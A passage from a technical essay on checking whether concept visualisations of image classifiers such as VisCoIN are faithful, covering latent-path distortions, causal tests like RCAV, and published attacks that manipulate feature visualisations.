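| Keep the concepts fixed, and train a second generator and translator on faces in which squinting and beards are unrelated | Raising the concept changes both | Raising the concept changes only the squint |
| Copy only the edited chin into the unedited picture and re-encode it | The activation rises | The activation stays the same |
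| Compare real bearded and beardless faces, none of them squinting | The bearded faces have higher activations | The activations are similar |

Parekh and colleagues trained a new concept dictionary for ProgressiveGAN, so VisCoIN's results with that generator do not count as the first test. A second generator trained on the same portraits would also be a weak test, because it could learn the same correlation.

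When an edit changes two properties at once, re-encoding the whole edited picture would not show which one the concept represents, because either could raise the activation. Copying one region separates the properties only if they occupy different places, so it works for eyes and chins but not for the colour and texture of the same feathers. The edge of the copied region might also affect the network.

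Using real photographs avoids both the generator and the artificial edges, but photographs with unusual combinations may be scarce and may differ from other photographs in other ways. Parekh and colleagues do not report any of these tests for the two face concepts, so the cause of the mixtures remains unknown.

### Straight paths through latent space

VisCoIN moves the latent vector along a straight line, but the latent vectors of realistic images may lie in a curved region. If the line leaves that region, the picture can change in ways unrelated to the concept.

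Imagine a two-dimensional latent space in which realistic faces lie on a circle of radius 1. The angle controls the smile and the distance from the centre controls the contrast. The edit starts at (1, 0) and moves in the direction (0, 1), so after a step of length t it reaches (1, t). The angle is then arctan t and the distance is √(1 + t²):

| Step t | Angle (smile) | Distance from the centre (contrast) |
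|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1 |
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 1.005 |
| 1 | 45° | 1.41 |
| 3 | 72° | 3.16 |

At first, almost all of the change is in the smile. With large steps, the smile barely widens while the contrast keeps rising. A viewer who compared only the first and last pictures might think the concept stood for both the smile and the contrast.

For small t, the change in the smile is proportional to t and the change in contrast is proportional to t². Halving a small step therefore halves the change in the smile and reduces the change in contrast to a quarter. One can check for this by measuring both properties at several small steps. A change that shrinks much faster than the step probably comes from the straight path. The check can't identify a second property that changes in proportion to the step, such as the beard in the example with a cosine of 0.6.

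The direction used to raise a concept also affects what a viewer sees. When Gu and colleagues raised a [CLS] feature, the plain gradient changed the whole picture, while patch-feature directions mainly changed the bird's neck. A viewer who saw only the plain-gradient pictures could easily have given the feature a different name. It therefore helps to raise a concept along several directions and give most weight to the changes they have in common.

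FeatInv matches evenly blended feature maps poorly, which suggests that a line between two natural feature maps can pass through unsuitable activations.

### Whether the network uses the property

Even if the four assumptions hold and concept k stands for spots, the classifier may ignore spots when it identifies a species, because the image decoder and the classifier can use different parts of the same activations. For example, let the score for a species be v · h, with v = (1, 0), and let the spot concept have the direction (0, 1). Raising the concept might change h from (2, 1) to (2, 4). The image decoder may then draw many more spots, but the score remains 2.

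The reverse inference also fails because, as Gu and colleagues note, a changed prediction does not identify the visual property behind it. So evidence of what a concept looks like cannot replace evidence that the network uses it, or vice versa.

Doumanoglou and colleagues make a similar distinction between their two directions. The reading direction can locate a concept in an image but doesn't show whether the prediction depends on it. To find out, they move the activations along the writing direction and measure the change in the class probabilities. This test, called RCAV, gives a score between −1 and 1. A score near −1 means that the concept consistently lowers the probability of the class, a score near 1 means that it consistently raises it, and a score near zero means that it has no consistent effect. RCAV also compares the result with the effect of random directions, since a large enough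 change in almost any direction might alter a prediction.

This test needs no generator, but edits that push activations outside their normal range can still make it misleading. When the classifier processes the edited activations, they could change its prediction through a pathway that photographs never activate. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the classifier normally uses spots.

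The answer also applies only to the predictor tested, which in VisCoIN is g, not the original classifier f. For DINOv2, researchers can ask the question only about a particular classifier trained on its features, and the answer may differ for another classifier.

### How far the criticism of feature visualisation applies

Geirhos and colleagues call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change the picture for a unit without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test images. They showed two ways to do this for activation maximisation.

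Researchers added a small circuit to Inception-V1, built around a detector that distinguishes photographs from optimised images. The circuit passes on the activation of a feather unit when the input is a photograph and of a donut unit when it is an optimised image. The resulting unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a donut. Using such circuits for every unit in the last layer reduced ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

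One attack on a ResNet50 added units that stay at zero for natural images and become active only at the much higher activations reached during optimisation. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, while the network's accuracy did not change. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) describes another attack, which fine-tunes the network mainly in the region the optimiser passes through.

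The detector circuit could affect re-encoding, where the network's input is a generated image, but not the basic procedure of encoding a photograph, editing its activations and decoding them, where the network receives only a real photograph. Somebody could build a network that shows the expected rise in activation on generated images but behaves normally on photographs. Re-encoding is therefore a useful check unless somebody may have manipulated the network.

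The added units are a more direct threat to methods such as RecSAEI, in which the edited tokens pass through the network's last layer. A unit added there could stay inactive until a concept's activation exceeded its natural maximum, then make the decoder draw something unrelated. Both attacks are extrapolations from published ones, but they are another reason to distrust pictures made with extreme values of λ.

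An attacker could also tamper with the parts that make the picture instead of the classifier. Parekh and colleagues warn that someone could make VisCoIN give deceptive interpretations by corrupting its training or using altered pretrained models.

#### Ambiguity without an attacker

Pictures can be unreliable in a similar sense even if nobody has tampered with the system. Suppose two concepts always have the same activation z. VisCoIN's linear translator then adds z(a₁ + a₂) to the latent vector, where a₁ and a₂ are the columns for the two concepts. Adding any vector δ to the first column and subtracting it from the second leaves the sum unchanged:

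(a₁ + δ) + (a₂ − δ) = a₁ + a₂

Every reconstruction and every prediction therefore stays the same. But raising only the first concept now moves the latent vector along a₁ + δ instead of a₁, which can produce a completely different visible change. The reconstruction loss cannot determine which change is right. If the two activations are very similar but not identical, the loss can distinguish the columns only weakly.

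This limitation is serious because top-activating images cannot separate concepts that are active in the same images. A sparse autoencoder's features have the same ambiguity, although its sparsity penalty discourages it from keeping two features that are always active together. Training on photographs in which the two properties occur separately would reduce the problem, if such photographs exist.

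#### What the theory rules out

Geirhos and colleagues proved that a unit's extremes cannot guarantee correct predictions about other images, even if the unit is known to compute a convex function. Among the 12 classes of function they studied, the extremes guarantee exact prediction only for constant functions and for linear functions of a single input, with or without an offset.

The theorem does not apply directly to a series of decoded pictures, because such a series starts from a real photograph and re-encoding can supply the activation at several points between the extremes. However, if nothing is known about a function, no finite set of examples, whether photographs or generated images, can determine its value elsewhere. The theorem is therefore a reason to test every proposed name on new images, but not to prefer one kind of example to another.

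Their practical advice carries over more fully. They recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, combining them with real examples, and checking whether any new kind of visualisation activates each layer much as natural images do. For the spot concept, one could compare the activations for birds with generated spots to those for real birds with dense spots, using unspotted birds as a baseline. A poor match would be evidence against the generated pictures, though a good match would not prove them right. Other classifiers recognise most of FeatInv's reconstructions, but that test compares only final predictions and could miss differences in earlier layers.
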